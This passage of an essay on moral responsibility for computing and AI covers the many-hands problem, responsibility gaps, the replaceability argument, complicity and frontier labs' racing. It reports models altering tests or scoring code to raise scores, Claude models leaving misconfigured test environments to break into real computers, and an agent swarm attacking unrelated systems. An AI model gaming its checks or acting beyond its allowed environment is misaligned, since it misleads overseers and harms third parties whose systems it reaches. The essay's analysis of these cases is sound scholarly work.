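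Machine learning involves even more people. One team defines the task and collects the data, another trains many versions of a model and picks the best, and a third monitors how it behaves in use. These teams often start with a model that another company trained, and that model has many contributors of its own. The fraud model's bias could have entered at any of these stages. But Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harm a technical problem that people can solve. If a company kept no record of which data went into its model, it is partly responsible for its own ignorance.

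Programmers have long said, correctly, that all large programs contain bugs, but this becomes an evasion when they use it to excuse a mistake that ordinary care would have caught. With machine learning, the excuse is more plausible because even a well-made model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can describe any patient it misdiagnoses as one of the expected 6%. That may be a fair answer if doctors knew the error rate and agreed to it. But an average can hide uneven errors. The fraud model could be 94% accurate overall while making most of its mistakes about people who write badly.

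People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet causes a death without intending anything. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders are more willing to call an artificial agent accountable, roughly as we might correct a dog for damaging property, but they don't call it responsible. One practical advantage of their proposal is that engineers can modify or delete a program that behaves badly without first settling who was at fault. But retraining the fraud model would not help the man without a flat. He could still reasonably ask who had approved the model and whether they would compensate him.

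Ownership without liability is the most deliberate of the barriers. Software companies use licences to assert their rights over a program and disclaim responsibility for how well it works. Customers legally agree to these terms when they click "accept", but other people the program affects, such as a claimant whose payments stop, never agreed to them.

When nobody accepts responsibility, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A pilot or maintenance worker with little control over an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the people higher up. The operator in Tyler could easily have been blamed this way if she had not remembered exactly what she typed,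 and the clerk at the benefits agency could be too.

### A gap, or too many people to blame?

In the cases so far, somebody could at least in principle have predicted what the machine would do. The Therac-25, for example, followed its program exactly. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines are different. In his view, we hold manufacturers or operators responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle, so it would be unfair to blame them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

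Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies by whether the writer thinks the gap exists and, if so, whether they worry about it. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates one. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. According to *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, if people release machines for which nobody is responsible, it will be because they decided to trust a learning algorithm and do without the practices that assign responsibility.

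This last reply seems to me the best answer to Matthias, because it includes a choice he overlooks, the decision to release a system despite knowing that its errors can't be predicted. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows that she can't and lets go of the lead anyway. Similarly, an engineer need not foresee each wrong flag to know that a model she has barely tested will produce some. The gap remains only for harm of a kind that nobody could have anticipated even after careful testing. Such harm does happen, as with new drugs, and then it may be right to compensate the victim without blaming anyone.

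If 200 people are responsible for the fraud model, as Kiener's idea of abundant responsibility allows, each may wait for somebody else to apologise or fix it. A company can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who will deal with complaints, regardless of who is at fault.

Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, in that every option sacrifices something important, and making them is a heavy burden. If two patients need the last ventilator, letting a machine choose might spare a doctor years of guilt. Because this argument is about relieving people of terrible choices, it does little to excuse a benefits agency that could have avoided the harm by checking its system's flags.

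*Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) connects part of the disagreement to debates about responsibility that are older than computers. One is whether we hold people responsible because they already are, or whether being responsible depends on our practices of holding people to account. If it depends on our practices, we can close a responsibility gap by changing them, for example by requiring anyone who releases a learning machine to answer for it. But someone who thinks blame requires control and foresight would say that such a rule only determines who must pay compensation.

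### How developers see their own part

The gap also has a forward-looking version, in which people fail to see or act on their duties before any harm occurs. Two interview studies suggest that this version exists among AI developers. In one, *The ethical agency of AI developers*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2023) interviewed 40 developers and found that they had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

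Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, academia and open-source projects. The engineers often thought the questions in guidelines for responsible AI were not their responsibility or were beyond their power to address. Because they built parts for other people to combine, they could see a possible harm as a matter for someone earlier or later in the chain. For example, an engineer who makes a general language model may not know that a benefits agency will use it, while the agency's contractor may assume the engineer has already tested it for bias.

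Interviews with 67 people cannot show how common these attitudes are, and a developer who feels powerless may be right. But the studies do suggest that having many people involved causes problems not only after an accident but also before it, when everyone may assume that somebody else is checking and so nobody does.

### The Rules

A group of philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and practitioners tried to deal with this problem at a workshop in March 2010 and began a short statement, *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, better known as "the Rules". Miller (2011) describes it as an evolving document that 50 people had helped to write. By the end of 2012, more than 50 people from nine countries had signed it (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012). Anyone could sign the Rules, including people who only use computers, whereas professional codes set out the duties of a society's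 members.

Under Rule 1, everyone who helps make a computing artifact or put it into use is morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with one another and with anyone who knowingly uses the artifact. The rule covers the engineer, her manager, and the agency.

Rule 2 addresses the problem of many hands. Under it, responsibility is not "a zero-sum game", in which each extra person leaves less for everyone else. This makes sense for blame, though not for money. If a court awards the man £10,000, two companies can pay half each, but if two people push a car over a cliff, neither is only half to blame. People can still differ in how responsible they are, because each answers for effects to the degree that she could reasonably have foreseen them. An engineer who has seen the test result is therefore more responsible than a colleague who has not.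 A company might try to exploit this by telling its staff very little, but the word "reasonably" gives some protection, since an employee who avoids asking obvious questions could have foreseen more than she did.

Under Rule 3, people who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use. The agency can't pass all its responsibility back to the company, especially if it uses a model for a purpose its makers never intended. Grodzinsky and colleagues suggest that a user with a new purpose should consult the makers first.

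Under Rule 4, builders and users must make a reasonable effort to take account of the sociotechnical system in which the artifact will be used, including its people, laws, customs and equipment. The programmer of the X-ray device failed to do this. To follow the rule, our engineer must find out whether agency staff really check the flags. If they are supposed to check 500 a day, she should probably assume that they won't.

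Rule 5 forbids deceiving users about the artifact, its foreseeable effects or the system around it. It is the clearest of the five rules and perhaps the easiest to obey. AECL broke it, at least in spirit, when it told one hospital after another that there had been no similar injuries. Some employees who said this may have believed it, but the company was in a position to know it was false.

The Rules leave a lot to judgement, and nobody enforces them. They are most useful for answering excuses. Someone who admits she could have foreseen a harm can't avoid responsibility by pointing to the size of her team.

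### Control over code that AI wrote

The engineer in the example wrote her own scoring code, but she might not do so today. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line.

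Suppose an engineer contributed 200 lines a day in 2024 and can carefully review ten lines a minute. (Both numbers are invented.) Reviewing a day's code would have taken her 20 minutes. At 45 times the volume, she would have 9,000 lines a day to review, which would take 15 hours. She would have to skim, rely on automatic checks, or slow down.

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and considers what they imply for software teams. It argues that a developer can approve a change without controlling it. For example, an agent that adds a feature may also set how long users' personal data is kept. If the developer approves the change without noticing, nobody may have chosen that period deliberately.

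The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define control more exactly. They say that people have meaningful control over a system only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts. A model that tells wolves from huskies by detecting snow fails this test, because the farmer who uses it wants to know whether an animal is a wolf. Tracing requires at least one person to have understood the system well enough, and been morally aware enough, to answer for what it does. An engineer who only skims 9,000 lines of code before approving them is unlikely to understand the system well enough.

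Still, a person can control a program without reading all of its code, by saying precisely what it must do and testing whether it does it. Programmers have relied for decades on software that other people wrote, and a chief engineer doesn't inspect every bolt in a bridge. AI reviewers may also find errors that a tired human would miss. But testing works only if the tests are sound, and the evaluation group METR reported that leading models had altered tests or scoring code to raise their scores. Cheong and colleagues, who cite this report, recommend putting a named person in charge of the tests, keeping each change small enough for one reviewer to read, making agents refer certain choices to a human, and recording who approved what. These ideas seem sensible, though nobody has yet tried them with software teams.

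A record of approvals would make it harder for people to say only that "the agent decided". But it could turn the reviewer into a moral crumple zone if her employer gives her 15 hours of reading for an eight-hour day and then blames her for what she missed. Her responsibility has shifted towards what she asks the agent to do and how she checks its work. The managers who set her workload are responsible for giving her enough time to do both properly.

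### When the builders have warned of catastrophe

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Evan Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he gave his estimate of more than 10%. If a catastrophe happened, these people might find it hard to say that they hadn't foreseen it.

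Builders who have publicly warned about a general kind of harm couldn't say they didn't foresee it. A landlord who has told his tenants that the wiring is dangerous can foresee a fire without knowing which socket will start it. A person is negligent if she should have noticed a risk and didn't, and reckless if she knew about it and took it without good reason. A public warning shows that the builders knew about the risk, so they would have to answer a charge of recklessness rather than negligence.

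Because the leaders warned of the danger, they cannot use the excuse that they could not have known about it, but they might still have a justification for going ahead. They could argue that the benefits are worth the risk, or that less careful people would otherwise build the same systems. Whether such arguments succeed depends on the odds and on what precautions the companies took. It would be perverse to blame the leaders more than rivals who stayed silent just because they gave a warning. AECL's silence left hospitals unable to protect their patients, whereas a warning at least gives other people a chance to respond.

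A junior engineer at one of these companies has heard the warnings too. The warnings don't specify which code might contribute to a disaster, so hearing them doesn't make her as responsible as someone who has seen a specific danger. But she still has reason to ask what her work makes possible, and to take a worrying test result more seriously than she would at a company that makes spreadsheet software.

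### Models that left their test environments

The danger was much more definite in the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models during testing. Companies give their models simulated targets to test whether they can break into computers, but in these tests misconfigured environments left real computers within reach. Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents by September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but judged that they had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

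The people who built the tests helped to cause the break-ins most directly, by leaving a connection open. They may not have known about it, but they knew they were asking a capable model to attack computers, so they could foresee what an open connection might lead to. Before starting, they could have tried to reach an outside address from within each environment. They could also have blocked outside traffic by a means that didn't depend on the test's own settings, which would have served the same purpose as the Therac-20's independent circuits. Unless someone prevented them from taking these precautions, they meet all three conditions for some blame, though an honest slip in a complicated setup deserves much less blame than carelessness.

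The engineers who trained the models were further from the event. They had not opened the connection, and they might never have seen the test environments. But the models' conduct was also a cause, since a model that stopped when its surroundings looked real would have done less harm. The trainers could have foreseen the general problem, because a model that learns to complete tasks may learn to ignore reasons for stopping. They could have tested for it by putting signs of real systems in a safely sealed environment. It is less clear that they could have predicted, before seeing it happen, that a model would give too much weight to being told it was in a simulation, and this gives some support to Matthias's argument.

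Managers had approved tests without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. They had a decent reason, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, and a company needs to know. But with the safeguards off, the isolation of the test environment mattered much more. A manager who made that decision could have asked who had checked the network settings, or required a second person to check them again, without understanding the settings herself. She also had the authority to delay the tests, which a junior test builder may have lacked.

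Only the company as a whole could compare reports from different teams, inspect every test environment after the first incident and stop similar tests until the inspection was finished. How much blame it deserves for a later incident depends on whether, by the time it happened, its staff understood an earlier one, and the dates of disclosure don't show this. Anthropic published what had happened, which AECL had failed to do, so other companies could look for the same fault in their own tests. Anthropic also owed the owners of the systems, who had agreed to none of this, a prompt warning, an explanation and help with repairing any damage.

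## "If I do not build it, someone else will"

Suppose the engineer with the fraud model resigns before Friday. Her manager passes the scoring code to a colleague, who finishes it a week late, and the same man still loses his payments and his flat. She has given up her salary and he is no better off. Weizenbaum thought it thoroughly immoral to excuse oneself in this way, but plenty of conscientious people find the reasoning hard to escape. It is known as the replaceability argument:

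1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it about as well and about as soon.
2. So the project, and any harm that comes of it, will be much the same whether or not I refuse.
3. What matters morally about a choice is the difference it makes.
4. So it is not seriously wrong for me to do the work.

We can use arithmetic to test the claim that someone else would build the system, but not to settle the moral claim that all that matters is the difference an engineer's refusal would make.

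### What one refusal changes

A hypothetical project needs 100 equally productive engineers for 24 months, or 2,400 engineer-months of work. One of them turns the job down. The company takes three months to replace her, and the new engineer is 90% as productive. He does 18.9 engineer-months of work in the remaining 21 months, while she would have done 24 over the whole project. The project ends up 5.1 engineer-months short, about 0.2% of the total, and the team needs an extra day and a half to catch up.

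If nobody had replaced her, the project would have finished about a week late, so the replacement cancels nearly four-fifths of the effect of her refusal. If the man who replaced her left a rival AI company, that company now has a vacancy, and her refusal sets back AI development as a whole more than it sets back this one project. If he left a job writing hospital software, some of the loss from her refusal falls on the hospitals.

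A day and a half sounds trivial, but that depends on what is at stake. Suppose that delaying the whole industry by a year would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, which is 80 million expected deaths. A day and a half would then be worth about 330,000 lives. The catch is that she has delayed one project and not the industry. If a rival releases an equally capable model on the same date regardless, her refusal may save nobody. (And if the project would mostly cure diseases, the delay counts against refusing.)

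The sum changes a good deal with the circumstances. All the figures here are made up:

| Who refuses, and what the company does | Engineer-months lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer; replacement after 3 months, 90% as productive | 5.1 | 1.5 days |
| One engineer, whose example leads to one more refusal; same replacements | 10.2 | 3 days |
| One scarce specialist; replacement after 9 months, 50% as productive | 16.5 | 5 days |
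| Twenty engineers together; ten replacements after 6 months, 80% as productive | 336 | almost 4 months |

The row for the specialist probably understates her importance, because it treats all work as interchangeable. If her colleagues can't start the next stage until she has finished, a nine-month vacancy could hold up the whole project for months. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* claims that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to leave. That bargaining power may not last, since the companies are trying to automate AI research.

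When 20 engineers refuse together, the company runs out of suitable candidates. The project then loses an average of 16.8 engineer-months per refusal, more than three times the loss when one engineer refuses alone. Each of the 20 could truthfully have said beforehand that her own refusal would achieve very little. Staff at different companies might also refuse the same work at the same time, and Astral Codex Ten notes that agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies.

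Influence is the hardest part to estimate. If each refusal leads on average to half of another one, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two refusals. Wiener published his letter about the missile paper partly because he hoped others would refuse too. But influence can also make things worse. If the people who leave are the ones who used to object in meetings, the project is delayed by three days but also loses its best critics.

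### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued against judging an act only by the difference it makes to the outcome. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal.

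If we only compare the outcomes of George accepting and refusing the job, he should obviously accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive later than if his rival took it. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself, when each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. His argument, known as the argument from integrity, is that George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he lives by, and if he must drop it whenever other people's plans change which choice has the better outcome, his actions no longer come from his convictions.

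Williams explains why it can make sense to refuse a job even when refusing changes nothing. He also points out that, oddly, the replaceability argument gives a decent person a stronger reason to take a job the more ruthless the other candidates are, so a humane person should apply to be a torturer if the other applicants are sadists.

But we can't use integrity to decide which convictions are worth keeping. George's rival may believe in the weapons just as sincerely, and then he would be acting with integrity by working on them. So we need some other reason to think the work is wrong. Integrity also becomes less persuasive as the stakes rise. If George could delay by a year a weapon that would kill a million people, the victims might think he had put his principles ahead of their lives. Williams did not claim that integrity should always win. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim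 can shoot one of 20 captives to save the other 19, or refuse, in which case all 20 will be killed. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but he didn't think the answer was obvious.

The engineer with the fraud model may have no lifelong conviction about benefit fraud, just a test result that bothers her, so Williams helps her less than he helps George.

### Taking part in what others do

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz starts from the group instead of the individual conscience. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the fire was so great that any one crew could say their bombs had made no difference. If each man is responsible only for the difference he made, nobody is responsible for the destruction of the city. Kutz concludes that a person is accountable for what a group does if she intentionally takes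 part in it, however little difference her part makes.

Kutz's principle is a good answer to the excuse that someone else would have done the work, because the engineer chose to join in and her imaginary replacement did not. It works best when the group's goal is itself wrong. But the fraud team's goal is to catch false claims, and nobody wants the side effect of harming honest claimants. Similarly, nobody at a frontier AI company intends to cause human extinction. The principle applies more easily to the company's staff if the wrong is imposing a serious risk on people who have had no say, because the staff deliberately work together to build what creates that risk.

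The legal philosopher John Gardner objected, in *Complicity and Causality* (2007), that an accomplice must have contributed causally to the wrong. Suppose a man posts a key to some burglars to help them, but it arrives after they have climbed in through a window. It seems strange to hold him responsible for the burglary as we would the lookout. Gardner may well be right, but his requirement doesn't excuse the replaceable engineer, because she did write the code, just as a hired killer has killed his victim even if a second killer was waiting to do it.

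Complicity can also extend to too many people. Customers who pay for AI models help to fund the training of the next ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that the essayist Scott Alexander drew a parallel between using frontier models and helping to build them. Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison and rejects it as another form of the excuse that someone else will do it. Paying for a subscription and training the model surely differ greatly in degree, but Kutz's principle ignores how much each person contributes. To compare them we have to go back to something like the sum.

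Someone who is complicit in wrongdoing may still be right to carry on. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin discuss aid agencies in Rwandan refugee camps in 1994. Some people in the camps had taken part in the genocide, so the agencies could not feed the refugees without also helping killers. Lepora and Goodin think that complicity always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. On their view, an engineer who stays at a company she thinks reckless has to justify staying, but she may be able to do so.

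### When a company makes the argument

Executives apply the same reasoning to whole companies. They say dangerous AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have a careful developer at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. Fortune (2026) reports that many leaders of the major laboratories share the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's concerns, but that, according to Bengio, OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good.

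Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because one of them has shown that a careful company can also succeed commercially. He adds that existing models provide a lot of evidence about how AI goes wrong. Researchers at a company that trains models can study them during training, which outsiders usually can't do.

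Alexander defends a similar argument as a fallback. He would prefer a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes his alternative, in which careful companies build powerful AI with as long a lead as possible, use the lead to work on safety, and release the system just before less careful rivals catch up. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the policy Alexander opposes. Mowshowitz quotes him as putting the overall chance of doom at 25%, and the chance that a really good version of the plan would work at over 90%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months.

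Whether a careful company helps depends on how much it speeds up everybody else. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if only careless companies build advanced AI. A careful company then joins, with a one in three chance of getting there first, and the risk is 10% if it wins. But the extra competition makes the others hurry, which raises the risk to 17% if one of them wins. The overall risk is then about 14.7%, slightly lower than before. If the competition instead raises their risk to 18%, the overall risk is about 15.3%, and joining has made things worse. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the difference may be this small, so a company can easily persuade itself that joining lowers the risk.

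Every competitor can say the same thing. *Contra Scott on SURA*, by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, compares Alexander's plan with a much more nationalistic call for America to win. Buterin finds the tone completely different but the plans almost identical, since in both "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. One may be right, but a company's opinion of itself is nearly worthless as evidence, so we should judge it by what it does under pressure.

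Some of that evidence is discouraging. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. In 2025 OpenAI had also changed its safety framework to let itself relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If other companies adopt similar rules, each can use a competitor's weak safeguards to justify weakening its own.

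Anthropic has more supporters among people who worry about AI, but it is under the same pressure. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks his former employer had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that would let a court stop the training of a dangerous model only if the government proved an imminent risk, and then for only 45 days at a time. A company that wants to be trusted to build AI because it is careful should want somebody else to be able to stop it.

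### The leaders say they want to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

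Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called Amodei's essay the "right path forward". According to two people quoted by The Irish Times, Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe (The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much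 as necessary’*).

These statements considerably weaken the company-level argument, which depends on someone else inevitably building the system. For Anthropic, "someone else" mostly meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company, and their leaders had just said they wanted to slow down too. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio told the Security Council the race was "not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices.

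But wanting to slow down together does not commit a company to slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, had described the intense pressure on each company not to slow down first. Executives also feared that an agreement among themselves would break antitrust law. And some competitors did not want a slowdown. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* lists Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Trump administration among the opponents. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

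The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that helps distinguish two situations. In one, both sides would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. They need a way to check on each other, and Amodei's evaluators are a start. In the other, the leader pauses and the side that is behind speeds up to overtake it. Promises among the leaders can't prevent that, so replaceability remains a serious argument there. Even then, the argument doesn't rule out a short delay. If the nearest rival that refuses to slow down is nine months behind, the leaders can give up several months of their lead before anyone overtakes them.

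A company could also find out what its rivals would do by stopping first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving suggests that a company should announce a halt to research that makes models more capable, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody follows. If its rivals do carry on, the company falls somewhat behind. Irving acknowledges that the plan is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about how its rivals were responding. Still, an executive who rejects even a short, conditional pause can't blame competition alone for continuing.

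According to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, by early December Amodei had published a second essay on what AI laws should contain, and OpenAI had announced some form of embedded evaluators and had the newest frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. So the companies had made it easier to check on them, but they were still racing. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and concluded that nobody could rely on the industry to restrain itself.

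### Bengio's letter and the people who stay

Bengio did much of the early research behind modern AI. On 8 October 2026, he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work (Bengio, 2026). He said he was not judging those who stayed at these companies, and granted that they had far more information and resources than the public. But he thought that people who truly put safety first should leave.

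He began with self-deception. For years he had told himself that the dangers were remote and that others would fix them, because he loved the work and didn't want to believe it could do harm. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* points out that staff at these companies have an extra temptation now that Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees millionaires. That gives them a reason to check their thinking, ideally with someone who owns no shares. It doesn't show that they are wrong, and people who have resigned publicly will also want to believe they were right.

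His main reason was that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also told CBS News that even safety staff contribute to the danger in some ways. If a researcher fixes a fault that is holding up a release, the release happens sooner.

People who stay can answer that outsiders would not have known about some of the faults. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that safety staff see risks before anyone else. Tomek Korbak had helped find out why Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. But OpenAI had just dismissed all three, accusing them of sharing sensitive information without following the proper procedures. They said they had worked within the norms of the time, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid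 to speak. Their case supports both sides, because they did useful work that few others could have done, but the company could quickly end that work by dismissing them.

Bengio also did not accept the race as an excuse, whether the claim was that America must beat China or that each company must beat the others because only it would behave morally. He thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely. Alexander could agree and still think that some companies would do it less badly. The disagreement is about whether a less bad builder would be good enough. Someone who gives careful companies a 90% chance of success has a strong reason to help them, but someone who gives them a 10% chance should do almost anything else.

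Bengio also did not expect governments to regulate in time, but that could equally be a reason to stay. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours also thinks events may move too fast for legislation, and concludes that companies need staff who object "loudly and clearly" and sometimes quit and speak in public. 80,000 Hours has long recommended some safety and security jobs inside frontier companies, while warning that work that mainly makes models more capable may do harm. Wiblin argues that objectors have influence because companies are afraid of losing talented people. If so, threatening to leave is effective only if some people do leave.

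Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, on the sense of resignation he saw among colleagues who focused on making their own work as safe as possible. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff offers them another option. The Irish Times reports that when Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the group, she encouraged those who remained in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in ...". This answers Coxon's complaint only if they use that leverage.

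Finally, Bengio offered another place to work. He had founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was recruiting for his own project, so he had an interest in the answer, but the offer matters because a safety researcher who leaves a frontier company for LawZero takes her skill from one and adds it to the other. The company might replace her with someone less scrupulous, as the laboratory would have replaced George, and LawZero might have found somebody else just as good. She has to compare both replacements, and she probably knows more about who would take her job at the company.

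An engineer who can delay a release or tell outside evaluators what she has found has a better case for staying than one whose work only makes the next model more capable. She can check whether her influence is real by asking what the company has done differently in the past year because of her. If she can't think of anything, she may be staying for the salary. Even if she can name something, she could still decide now what would make her leave, and tell a friend outside the company, before the next release gives her a reason to put it off.

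## What the professional codes require

An engineer who wants to decide in advance what she will refuse to do can start with her profession's code of ethics, in which a professional society sets out its members' duties. Societies wrote these codes with engineers' problems at work in mind, such as a manager who overrules a safety concern, so a code can be more practical than a general theory of responsibility.

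A code binds people mainly because they have joined the society that publishes it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, expects its nearly 100,000 members to follow its code, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. The drafters wrote almost all of the code for everyone in computing, but ACM can discipline only its members. An engineer who never joined hasn't agreed to follow the code, although she may still agree with its principles. The codes don't bind companies directly either. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States applies its code to "real persons" because people do the work and set a company's policies.

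### Four codes and how they changed

ACM adopted codes in 1972, 1992 and 2018. The 1992 version replaced rules about particular technologies, which might go out of date, with broad principles. It also put less weight on monitoring members and more on teaching them to make ethical decisions, according to *Making a Positive Impact* in Communications of the ACM. By 2016 ACM thought this code was out of date too. Computers were helping to decide who got a heart transplant, and many of the questions reaching ACM's ethics committee were about AI and robotics.

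IEEE, a society for electrical engineers, now has many computer scientists and software developers as members. Under its earlier code, members agreed "to accept responsibility in making decisions" consistent with the public's safety, health and welfare (IEEE, 2013). In November 2017 the board voted unanimously to strengthen this, and members now promise to hold the public's safety, health and welfare paramount. If the public's safety conflicts with her employer's wishes, an engineer must therefore put safety first. The board also added commitments to ethical design and to helping people understand how technology, including "intelligent systems", affects society. Members also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation (IEEE, 2020).

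ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had earlier written a joint code for software engineers, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. The current version dates from 1999, has 80 clauses, and is the most detailed of the codes on software. It is meant for anyone who claims to be a software engineer or hopes to become one.

NSPE represents licensed engineers, so few people who build AI belong to it. But its code is unusually firm in requiring engineers to notify others when an employer overrules them on safety. Its Board of Ethical Review has also published decisions on hypothetical and real cases since the 1950s.

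NSPE's history also gives some reason for caution about what professions call ethics. Its code once banned competitive bidding, which NSPE defended by arguing that engineers competing on price would cut corners on safety. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that a professional association can't restrict competition on the theory that competition itself is bad for the public (NSPE, 2026). The ruling gives some basis to AI executives' fear that a joint slowdown would break antitrust law. Until 2001 the code also forbade engineers to take an active part in strikes or picket lines.

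None of the four codes has changed since 2020, so they all predate ChatGPT. The UK's Engineering Council, by contrast, updated its ethical principles in 2026, according to IGEM's *Engineering council publishes updated Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026). Milburn's *ISC2 launch a global code of conduct for cybersecurity professionals* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity organisation ISC2 introduced a code of conduct in March, partly in response to the challenges of AI.

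The Institution of Civil Engineers, a British society with members around the world, announced a revised code in April 2026 that repeatedly mentions AI. Members cannot delegate accountability to AI and must disclose how far they have used it (ICE, 2026). Supervisors must pay particular attention to work produced with the help of AI. Any use of AI must be justified, proportionate to the risk and in the public interest, "with clear benefits relative to alternative methods".

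These rules are for engineers who use AI, for example to design a bridge, not for the people who build the AI. Still, two of them would be demanding if a frontier AI company adopted them. The first would require the company to show that a new model had clear benefits over safer alternatives, not just that it was useful. The second says that members should not increase anyone's health, safety or welfare risks in the pursuit of commercial competitiveness. A company would find it hard to comply with this rule if it relaxed its safeguards because a rival had released a model without them.

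### The ACM clauses that matter for AI

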